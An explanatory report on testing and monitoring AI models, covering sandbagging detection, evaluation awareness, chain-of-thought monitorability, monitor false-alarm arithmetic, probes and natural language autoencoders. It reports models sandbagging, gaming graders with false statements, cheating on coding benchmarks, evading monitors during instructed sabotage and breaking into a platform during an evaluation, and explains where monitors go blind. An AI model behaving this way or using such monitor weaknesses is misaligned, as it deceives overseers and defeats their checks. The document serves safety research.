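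It's unclear how well this would work on a leading model. Models that sandbag because of a password may be easier to fix than models that sandbag to pursue their own aims. The blue team got its correct answers from a stronger model, which would be impossible for the most capable model, and people may not be able to write correct answers to the most dangerous tasks. The contest involved only one blue team and ten models, including those in a practice round, which is too few to estimate how often any method fails.

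Other ways of detecting sandbagging have their own problems. Psychologists use one of them to test whether patients are faking an impairment. On a multiple-choice test with four options, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 answers out of 100 right. Someone who gets only 10 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The method didn't catch them because they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. It would also miss a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one.

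Asking a model directly is not reliable either. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to both ordinary models and known sandbaggers. An ordinary Llama model with 70 billion parameters falsely confessed on three questions, and one with 8 billion did so on six.

Researchers are also trying to recover hidden abilities by intervening in the parts of a model that direct its attention to different words. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), which describes this approach, reports that deception probes work differently from model to model and struggle to generalise to new kinds of deception. It adds that most research on sandbagging has focused more on how models behave and how to recover their abilities than on what changes inside them.

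### Models that recognise tests

A model can detect that it is being tested and still perform as well as it can. Evaluation awareness therefore undermines a capability test only if the model also has a reason to hide what it can do. It does much more damage to tests of propensity, because a model with bad aims has an obvious reason to behave well while people are watching.

Apollo Research could not rely on its alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6 because of the model's evaluation awareness. In its review of Anthropic's risk report on the model, METR (2026) recommended a deeper investigation of the problem. The problem persists in newer models. Transformer, an AI news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being in an evaluation much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even though it writes down less of its thinking. Apollo tested Astra before its release and concluded that the model's low rates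 of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

This makes some encouraging results hard to interpret. In one of OpenAI's tests, the models faced extremely difficult hacking problems and could cheat by attacking part of the testing system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a serious attack in 55.4% of its attempts, while Astra never did. Astra may have learned to respect limits, or it may have recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI warns that the result does not show Astra would respect every limit in real use. It asks readers to interpret its alignment results alongside its findings on evaluation awareness.

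The same system card also reports that when OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing, the model was able to remain undetected. This doesn't show that Astra tends to sandbag unprompted, but it does mean that a clean report from the monitors would be weak evidence that a model was trying its best on a capability test.

How often a model mentions tests is a poor measure of its awareness of being tested. Forkast, another news site, quotes Apollo's warning about GPT-5.6 Sol that less talk of evaluation could mean the model was less aware, or that its awareness was "less visible to evaluators". In the calculation above, a tester who estimated *r* from the model's remarks would probably get too low a figure, and so set too low a limit on what the model can do. Methods that read a model's internal states can reveal some of the awareness it doesn't express.

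Models also misjudge tests. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted and got the test's purpose wrong. So the problem isn't hopeless yet, but better behaviour in future tests won't necessarily be good news. METR (2026), which evaluated Sol and observed it reasoning about the evaluation environment, says it could become more worried if later models show far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional pre-release test can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

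### From test scores to real effects

Tests can also overestimate what a model can do in practice. By 2025, leading models were outperforming experts on written biology tests, which suggested that they might help beginners do dangerous laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 76 people the internet alone and 77 the internet plus the leading AI models. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

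Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though that gap could plausibly be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

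The trial makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The participants' behaviour helps explain the gap between test scores and results. Experts write the questions in biology benchmarks using technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model. Heavier users did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because it's easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

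These beginners were also doing elicitation, but not very well. More experienced users might have got more out of the same models, so the results are another lower bound. The models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial is also less informative about an AI agent acting by itself. An agent attacking a computer network doesn't depend on a beginner's manual skill or judgement, so its test scores may predict its real-world performance better than the models' scores did in the laboratory trial.

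The low grades that Uuk and colleagues gave to studies of loss of control suggest that the gap between tests and real use extends beyond biology. They judged the evidence to be weak on the abilities that matter most for testing. They rated six of the eight properties they examined, including strategic deception, as "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. They called autonomous replication "speculative" because the two studies of it had conflicting results. They also rated both of the sandbagging studies they assessed as "speculative". They doubted that one measured what it set out to measure, and that the other's results would apply to real use.

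Uuk and colleagues' most surprising verdict was that situational awareness, which includes the ability to tell a test from real use, was "weakly implausible". In the best-designed study they found, the models mostly failed tests of it. In other studies, models that seemed to recognise a test might only have memorised a public benchmark. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict depends heavily on how strictly one grades the studies, and that it becomes "weakly plausible" with more generous grading. They also stopped searching for studies in August 2025, before the evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, which make the verdict look out of date. Even a good study's finding that models lack some ability can stop being true within a year.

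Uuk and colleagues recommend testing for deception by observing how models behave instead of asking them about themselves. The false confessions from the Llama models are consistent with this advice. But behaviour can also mislead testers if the model recognises the test.

### What a good enough measuring tool would have to do

A company needs to know how reliable its tests are before it can rely on a low score. The natural way to find out is to repeat Taylor and colleagues' contest on a much larger scale, with blinded evaluators, many models whose hidden abilities the organisers already know, and enough benign models to reveal false alarms. By the same calculation as for the sandbox, evaluators would have to catch about 60 sandbaggers in a row to be 95% confident that a method misses fewer than 5% of them. Some of the sandbaggers should hide their abilities for reasons other than a password,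 or the result might not apply to a model with aims of its own.

The tool would also have to draw out a model's abilities without teaching it anything new or relying on a stronger model for the answers. Evaluators would need to estimate how often the model recognises their tests, and that estimate couldn't depend on what the model writes. One approach would be to mix tests with real tasks and check whether the model behaves differently on the two, but this is only safe for tasks where a harmful action couldn't do real damage.

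Test scores also have to reflect what happens outside the test. For misuse, checking this requires more trials with real people, large enough to detect a moderate effect. These trials are slow. Two new models came out during the eight weeks of the biology trial, and Hong and colleagues published their results six months after it ended. A company can't wait that long before each release, so it would need quick tests whose results have matched those of slower trials in the past.

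The most useful result for control would be an estimate of how often the agent could get past a given set of safeguards, with a margin for abilities that testers failed to draw out. The company could then decide whether to strengthen the safeguards or take away some of the agent's permissions. It would still have to monitor the agent at work, because testers can't measure an ability that nobody has thought to look for.

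## The view that monitoring comes first

People who put monitoring first argue that many faults appear only in real use, so the most valuable tool is one that monitors agents after release. A released agent works for thousands of people, on code that no tester has seen and with instructions that no tester would have written. Monitoring also partly avoids the problem of evaluation awareness, because if a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will misbehave in real use, where the monitors are.

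ChatGPT has already shown faults of this kind. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a user who made an ambiguous request for an Excel macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows, and the mistake became apparent only when the user complained that all their data was gone. Sheahan had AI models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood was getting worse, then judge whether ChatGPT was to blame. Nobody had told these models which faults to look for, but the conversations they flagged were about twice as likely as others to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models.

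In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking evaluation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

### What to watch, who watches and when

A monitor should check an agent's inputs because attackers can plant instructions in the web pages and files it reads. Tool calls are the commands the agent runs and the changes it makes, so they are the most direct evidence of harm. OpenAI found that highly destructive actions generally look bad enough for a monitor to flag them without reading the agent's reasoning. Subtler misbehaviour is harder to recognise. For example, an agent that deliberately does poor safety research produces the same results as one that lacks the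 skill, and its reasoning may contain the only clue.

The simplest monitors are fixed rules, such as one that blocks any command to delete a live database. Rules are fast and cheap to run, but they only cover harms that somebody foresaw. A second model can take context into account, but it costs more to run and also makes mistakes. People usually have the best judgement but far too little time to review everything, so companies tend to apply rules to everything, have a model read most of it, and send people whatever the model flags.

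How well a model monitors depends on the agent it is watching. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which an agent secretly attempts a side task while doing its assigned work, and a monitor that expects only the assigned work tries to detect the side task. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), detection accuracy varied with the relative strength of the two models. Sheahan found that newer AI judges caught more real faults without raising more false alarms. A company that upgrades its agent should therefore expect to upgrade its monitor too.

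A monitor's timing matters as much as its accuracy. The reviewing agent in OpenAI's coding setup checks risky actions before they take effect, so it can prevent harm, but it delays the work and has to judge each step without seeing what follows. A monitor that reads the whole session afterwards has more evidence and more time, but it can only limit the damage. IT Brief UK, a trade news site, reported that OpenAI's internal monitor reviewed each session within 30 minutes of its ending. That is soon enough to stop a bad code change that is still waiting for release, but much too late to stop a password from leaking.

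*TrajAD* (2026) proposes a compromise in which a detector stops an agent before its next step if something looks wrong, and the agent returns to the step where the error occurred. Going back can undo a change to a file but not a sent email, so it makes sense to check irreversible actions beforehand and most others afterward.

### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so it catches 9 of the harmful actions and also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless ones. If each alert takes five minutes to review, the company needs about 84 hours of review a day, a full day's work for ten or eleven people. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is for a harmful action. Reviewers who see that many false alarms will probably start dismissing alerts too quickly and miss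 some of the 9 harmful actions that the monitor flagged.

Harmful actions are so rare that almost all the review work comes from false alarms. For one person to get through the alerts in an eight-hour day, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Alternatively, a slower and stronger model could read the alerts first. If it dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, people could review the remaining 58 or so alerts in about five hours, but the company would miss roughly one more harmful action a day.

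These figures are invented, but OpenAI's are of a similar size. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had GPT-6 Astra carry out the last turn of each in a simulation. The monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) as serious, meaning that a reasonable user would strongly object. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 630 serious alerts. The monitor also flagged 13.6% of the tasks for minor problems, such as overstating confidence. Reviewing that share of a million tasks would take more than 11,000 hours, so people can only review the alerts rated as serious, and they would miss any sabotage that the monitor rated as minor.

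A lack of alerts is also hard to interpret. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months, and that no real conversation had triggered the highest severity level. Perhaps nothing that bad happened, or perhaps the monitor missed it. To find out, a company has to plant harmful actions and count how many the monitor catches.

### Why repeated misbehaviour can still go unnoticed

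Even a mediocre monitor might seem good enough against an agent that has to misbehave many times to do serious damage. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated tests. If the monitor catches each harmful act with probability *p*, independently of the others, its chance of catching at least one of *n* acts is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With a recall of only 30%, a monitor would have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten acts.

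But the misses may not be independent. Suppose two kinds of plot are equally common, and the monitor catches 60% of the acts in one kind and none in the other. Its average recall is still 30%, but its chance of catching at least one of a plot's *n* acts is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4^*n*).

| Harmful acts in the plot | Chance of catching at least one if misses are independent | Chance if half of all plots are invisible to the monitor |
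|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |
| 10 | 97% | 50% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 50% |

The second figure never goes above 50%, however many acts the plot involves. If the agent knows which kind of plot the monitor can't recognise, it will always choose that kind, and that figure falls to zero. Anthropic worries about this kind of clustered failure.

Testers therefore have to measure recall separately for each kind of harm, and against an agent that is trying to get past the monitor. When Astra was instructed to commit sabotage in a simulated copy of OpenAI's systems, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's normal monitoring but rarely evaded a specialised monitor that had access to everything and was allowed many false alarms. A second monitor helps most if it has different weaknesses from the first, and two copies of one model reading the same text will probably miss the same things.

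### Looking for harms that nobody has described

Most AI monitors look for known harms. Developers either train a classifier on examples of harmful and harmless behaviour, or describe the harm to a model and ask it to watch for that. Anomaly detection instead learns what is normal and flags departures from it. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses records of an agent's past runs to work out which tools it uses, in what order and under what conditions, then flags runs that don't fit. If a customer service agent had always looked up an order before refunding it, a refund without a lookup would stand out.

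Anomaly detection is less developed than classifiers, partly because its success is harder to measure. Developers can count how many labelled examples a classifier gets right, but there are no labelled examples of harms nobody has thought of, so researchers have to test anomaly detectors on harms they already know about. Unusual behaviour is also often harmless, since people keep finding new uses for agents, and harmful behaviour that happens every day may look normal. The review *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) found no method in the papers it covered that directly tackled anomalies in an agent's actions as it carries them out. That seems a little too harsh as a verdict on the whole field, given *TraceAegis* and *TrajAD*.

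A more practical version compares groups of agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) starts from a case where an ordinary AI judge failed. Some agents taking a coding test had looked up the correct answer in the project's history. The judge, Claude Opus 4.6, labelled this "a routine investigation step" and identified the cheating only after reading a report of the problem.

The tool Hodoscope breaks the agents' records into single actions and has a model summarise each one, leaving out project-specific details. It then places the summaries on a map, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of agents has many more actions than the others. A person looks at a few actions from those areas and decides whether anything is wrong. On the coding benchmark Commit0, the map revealed that one model had been copying the original code it was supposed to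 rewrite. After the maintainers closed the loophole, its score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. Across three benchmarks, reviewers following the tool's suggested order would have needed to check 6 to 23 times fewer actions to find the first confirmed case of cheating than if they had picked actions at random.

The comparison only works if the groups behave differently, so the cheating would not have stood out if every model had cheated equally often. The cheating was also fairly common. It made up about 2% of a model's actions in one of the three cases, whereas the company in the example above is looking for ten in a million. For now, the tool may be most useful for finding new kinds of misbehaviour that ordinary monitors can then look for. When Zhong and colleagues gave weaker AI judges instructions that included examples found by Hodoscope, some of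 the judges became more accurate.

### When no single agent does anything wrong

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight coders, to see how individually aligned agents can do harm together. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting the first target on the test patients would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

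Teams made worse choices than single agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how the model behaves alone, or even from how a team of the same model behaved on another task.

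More monitoring inside the team did not reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues had agents review each other's work, sometimes with explicit instructions to look for safety problems, and gave them a group chat. Two other changes worked much better, especially together. The manager wrote a document of safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became the safety lead, who was responsible for the finished product and could change any file.

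The explanation seems to be diffusion of responsibility, which is also why a bystander in a crowd may not call an ambulance. Team members were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and when they noticed harm they were more likely to ignore it or leave it to someone else. In the sepsis task, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher on safety than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviours explained much less of the difference in the recommender task, so diffusion of responsibility is probably only a partial explanation.

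A company that monitors each agent separately could miss this problem, since every coder may be doing what it was told. Something with the authority to change the combined result has to check it. But the agents in the study were all cooperative. A safety lead with bad aims would be well placed to do harm, so the team would still need an outside monitor.

### Why a model might write its plans down

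Chain-of-thought monitoring is the most promising kind of monitoring and probably the most fragile. About 40 researchers, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued for it in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025). They point out that misbehaving models have often written their plans in their reasoning, with phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". They say this may happen because a model tends to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to, or because it can't do the task otherwise.

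The second reason comes from the design of transformers, the type of model behind nearly all leading AI systems. To produce each word, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers, and the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning it can do in sequence. Results from the upper layers can get back to the lower ones only through the words the model has written, which it rereads to produce the next word. Any line of reasoning too long for the stack must therefore go through the text, which people can usually understand because models learn to write from human language.

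This argument is stronger than an appeal to habit, but it has limits. It implies that some of the reasoning for a hard task will be in the text, but the incriminating part might be short enough for the model to do without writing it down. A model could also start to use words in ways that people can't follow, and some harmful actions need hardly any reasoning.

### Does written reasoning show the real cause?

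Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing. The model may settle on an answer before writing a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing more words provides, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each has its own test. Researchers can add a hint to the question and check whether the reasoning mentions using it, alter the reasoning and check whether the answer changes, or paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model does worse.

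Current models fail some of these tests. In an OpenAI test that used health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but in its reasoning the model gave what looked like an independent justification. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic also keeps finding unfaithful reasoning in its own audits, though less of it in more powerful models.

A monitor can be useful even if the reasoning it reads is incomplete. For example, an agent might not explain why it wants to turn off the logs but still write that it is about to do so. But accurate reasoning won't help if the monitor misreads it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore treats faithfulness (whether the text reflects the model's computation) separately from monitorability (whether a monitor can use the text to detect harm), since either can fail. For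 control, monitorability is the property to measure directly, by checking whether a monitor catches more harm with access to the reasoning than without it.

### How training can make reasoning less informative

If developers penalise a model during training for bad plans that a monitor finds in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up those plans or by no longer writing them down. Training will tend to favour the second if cheating still earns a better score on the task.

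*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) tested this by rewarding models both for doing a task and for satisfying a monitor. The experiments measured how much the reasoning revealed about the result beyond what the prompt revealed. On a set of programming problems, the model cheated less for roughly the first 400 training steps, then went back to cheating once its reasoning no longer revealed it. The reasoning became less informative and the monitor less accurate. On two sets of mathematical tasks, some of this happened even without a reward for satisfying the monitor.

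Companies have also trained on chains of thought by accident. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examined one such case at OpenAI. The reviewer concluded that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake would have caused about the affected models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* is more critical. It warns that such mistakes could make deliberate misbehaviour look unintentional, and that later models could partly inherit the distorted reasoning if developers use the affected models to start their training. It also notes that Anthropic didn't rely much on chain-of-thought monitoring in its risk report, which limits the immediate damage.

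Training might also make models easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that rewarding informative reasoning did this, including for models that had become harder to monitor. It is unclear whether the gains would survive further training or hold for a model trying to evade the monitor.

### What the 2026 measurements found

OpenAI measures monitorability by having a model do a task and asking a second model, the monitor, questions about what the first one did. The monitor may have access to the first model's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. Astra often wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and left out evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that read only the actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but those that read both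 generally did worse.

Astra is also much better at controlling how its reasoning looks. OpenAI asked models to follow odd instructions while they reasoned, such as using only lowercase letters. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. A model that can disguise its reasoning when told to might never do so unprompted. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training. If OpenAI is right, avoiding such pressure isn't enough to keep a model monitorable.

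Other companies report smaller changes. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind's assessment that monitoring Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging compared to past models". Its reasoning is still readable, though, and it has no more control over that reasoning than an earlier Gemini model had. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its reasoning slightly better than Mythos Preview could. The companies use different tests, so it's hard to say whether Astra is an exception or the first clear case. Davies and Bearman want every developer to report five things: whether outsiders can read the raw reasoning and check the model's design, how readable the reasoning is, how faithful it is, how much harm the monitor misses, and how much access to the reasoning improves detection. Each of the three companies they audited reports some of these, but not all.

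### How much can a model do silently?

Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring can reply that their main argument still holds. Astra writes less when it doesn't need to write, but it still has to work through a sufficiently long plan in text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier experiments in which sufficiently hard tasks forced models to reveal their reasoning. OpenAI looked for concealed reasoning in Astra's text and found none, which also supports this argument.

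That is a good reply for now, but what counts as a long task keeps changing. Astra could do far more with its written reasoning turned off than earlier models could. The UK's AI Security Institute suggested that the length of task such a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. Sabotage that takes days of planning would probably still leave traces in the written reasoning, but a decision to approve a colleague's flawed code might not. New designs could weaken the argument further by letting models do more steps of reasoning before they write anything. Davies and Bearman mention press reports that Astra has such a design, though OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

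*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) concludes that developers need to test which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. For the coding agent, that would mean rerunning the sandbox-escape and sabotage tests with reasoning turned off. If the agent failed them, and the testers had good reason to think it was trying, the company could rely more on reading its reasoning. If it passed, the company would need another way to detect those harms. If monitorability keeps falling at this rate, OpenAI expects that it will soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is already looking into monitors that read a model's activations instead.

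## The view that reading models' internal states comes first

Tools that read a model's internal states should come first, on this view, because the evidence developers rely on most is getting weaker. A model may behave well only because it recognises a test, and some models now write down less of their reasoning. Activations, the numbers a model computes as it works, are another source of evidence, and Anthropic considers them hard for a model to control. A model can leave a plan out of its written reasoning, but if the plan affects what it does next, its activations must represent the plan in some form.

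*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros in one task, but it used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Nothing it wrote mentioned a grader, but when Anthropic's researchers converted its activations into text, the text referred to a grader and presented the added line as a way to mislead it. Someone reading only the output could have taken the false statement for a careless mistake.

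As with written reasoning, this advantage may not last if developers train models to satisfy the monitor. Casper and Mindermann see this risk for monitors in general.

### How a probe works

A probe is the simplest tool for reading activations. Suppose a company wants to detect requests for help with hacking. It collects prompts, labels each one harmful or harmless, runs them through the model, and records the activations at one layer, usually near the middle. A linear probe then estimates the probability *P* that a prompt is harmful:

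*P* = σ(*b* + (1/*n*) × Σ *w* · *x*ⱼ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *x*ⱼ is the list of activations at token *j*. The probe multiplies each number in that list by the matching weight in the list *w*, adds up the results, and averages over the tokens. It then adds a constant, *b*, and uses the function σ to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until *P* is close to 1 for the harmful examples and close to 0 for the harmless ones.

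Finally, the company chooses a threshold and flags every prompt whose *P* is above it. A lower threshold catches more attacks but produces more false alarms.

### Google's probes for hacking requests

Similar probes already protect some of Google's products. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested them on hacking requests sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They chose thresholds by counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. The table compares a plain linear probe, the improved probe they selected, and Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to judge each prompt.

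| Error | Linear probe | Improved probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in very long prompts because it averages over all the tokens. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 50 tokens makes up 1/18,000 of the average. The improved probe uses the highest score from any ten-token window, so harmless text elsewhere can't dilute the signal. It needed only short prompts for training. Training another type of probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

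Gemini has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. Kramár and colleagues estimate that running one costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model for the same job. In the best arrangement, the probe decided the clear cases and passed about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a lower overall error rate than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

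On its own, a probe like this would produce too many alarms for the company with the coding agent. At a false positive rate of 0.7%, a million harmless actions would set off 7,000 alarms. As a first filter for a stronger monitor, the probe could save a lot of money. Disguised attacks remain a problem, since any attack the probe scores as clearly harmless never reaches the stronger monitor.

### Training a probe without real examples

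Google's probes detect bad requests from users. To control an agent with bad aims, a company would need a probe for the agent's own intentions, and the training examples for that are much harder to get. Security experts can write a convincing request for help with an attack, but nobody can write the activations of a model that is secretly planning sabotage, and no company has a large, reliably labelled collection of them.

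Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as models told to lie or trained to have a fault. A deception probe will learn whatever most easily separates the deceptive examples from the honest ones. If every deceptive example begins with an instruction to deceive, the probe can get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, then miss deception that a model starts on its own. It might also learn to detect fiction or the topic of dishonesty. In a contest run by Taylor and colleagues, deception probes reacted to harmless habits as well as to sandbagging.

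The Gemini results suggest that a small change in the input can make a probe fail. The linear probe was trained on real attack requests labeled by experts, yet it failed when the attacks appeared in longer prompts. The difference between acting out deception and actually deceiving someone is probably larger than the difference between short and long prompts.

Companies could build better training sets from the misbehaviour their other monitors catch, such as the serious alerts from OpenAI's simulated coding tasks. But a probe trained only on those cases might detect only the kinds of harm that the other monitors already catch.

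### How NLAs turn activations into text

A probe answers one question that somebody thought to ask. A natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produces a description of an activation without being told what to look for. It uses three copies of the same model:

1. The target model is the one under study. Researchers freeze it, run text through it, and record its activation at one token and one layer, typically about two-thirds of the way through the model.
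2. The verbaliser receives that activation in place of a word and writes a few short passages describing it.
3. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the original activation.

Researchers train the second and third copies together. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original, and the reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more accurately from the descriptions. The idea is that if another model can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain a good deal of information about that activation.

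Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score the result by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, *h̄* is the average activation, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the system does no better than always guessing the average. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

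Untrained copies of the model write nonsense when given an activation. So before the main training, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and guess what a model would be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbaliser to imitate those guesses. This first stage is largely why the final descriptions are readable, since the reconstruction score doesn't reward readable or true sentences.

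In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The NLA's description at the end of that line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. About half the time, the model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house". The description had captured something that influenced the next line, though not completely.

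### Signs that Claude recognised its tests

NLAs have been most useful so far for finding evaluation awareness that a model doesn't express. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), NLAs showed signs of this awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16%, although Claude never mentioned suspecting a test. In real conversations on Claude's website, it was under 1%.

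To get these figures, the researchers picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description for each token, and had another model check the descriptions for references to a test. A response counted if at least one description contained such a reference. The researchers also checked whether the measure changed as expected. It rose when they added activations associated with being tested and fell when they subtracted them. On 11 sets of test prompts rewritten to be more realistic, it fell or stayed the same.

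Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use, but argue that it need not be a belief about being tested. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts, or the usual format of benchmarks, would respond the same way to every check. This is a fair objection to describing the results as Claude's thoughts, but it matters less to an evaluator, because a model that behaves differently whenever a prompt looks artificial will give misleading test results whether or not it has a belief about being tested.

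The percentages also don't estimate how often Claude recognises a test. In a test that gave Claude a chance to blackmail an engineer, Claude openly said it suspected a test more often than the NLA detected that suspicion, and the NLA found no sign of it even in tokens right next to such a statement. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure only for comparisons. An evaluator could use it to find out which of two tests seems more realistic to a model, but not to correct a capability score for the share of tests the model recognised.

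### Whether a good reconstruction means a true description

NLAs invent details. One wrongly claimed that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular historical source. Anyone can catch this error by rereading the passage, but an NLA's claims about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. Anthropic's researchers trust broad themes more than details, and trust claims more when they recur across neighbouring tokens. They found both kinds of claim to be true more often, but they could only test this on claims about the text.

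Šekrst and Geld think the problem is the reconstruction score, because a sentence can identify an activation without describing it correctly, just as you can find a library book by its shelf number without learning much about its plot. If the verbaliser wrote "James" whenever the text had "Mike", the reconstructor could learn the substitution and reconstruct the activation just as accurately.

Two small-scale experiments suggest that this can happen. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, researchers began an NLA's training with implausible statements instead of Claude's sensible guesses. The NLA reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary one, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that pairs of models in an artificial setting developed private codes, in which reconstruction depended on false wording.

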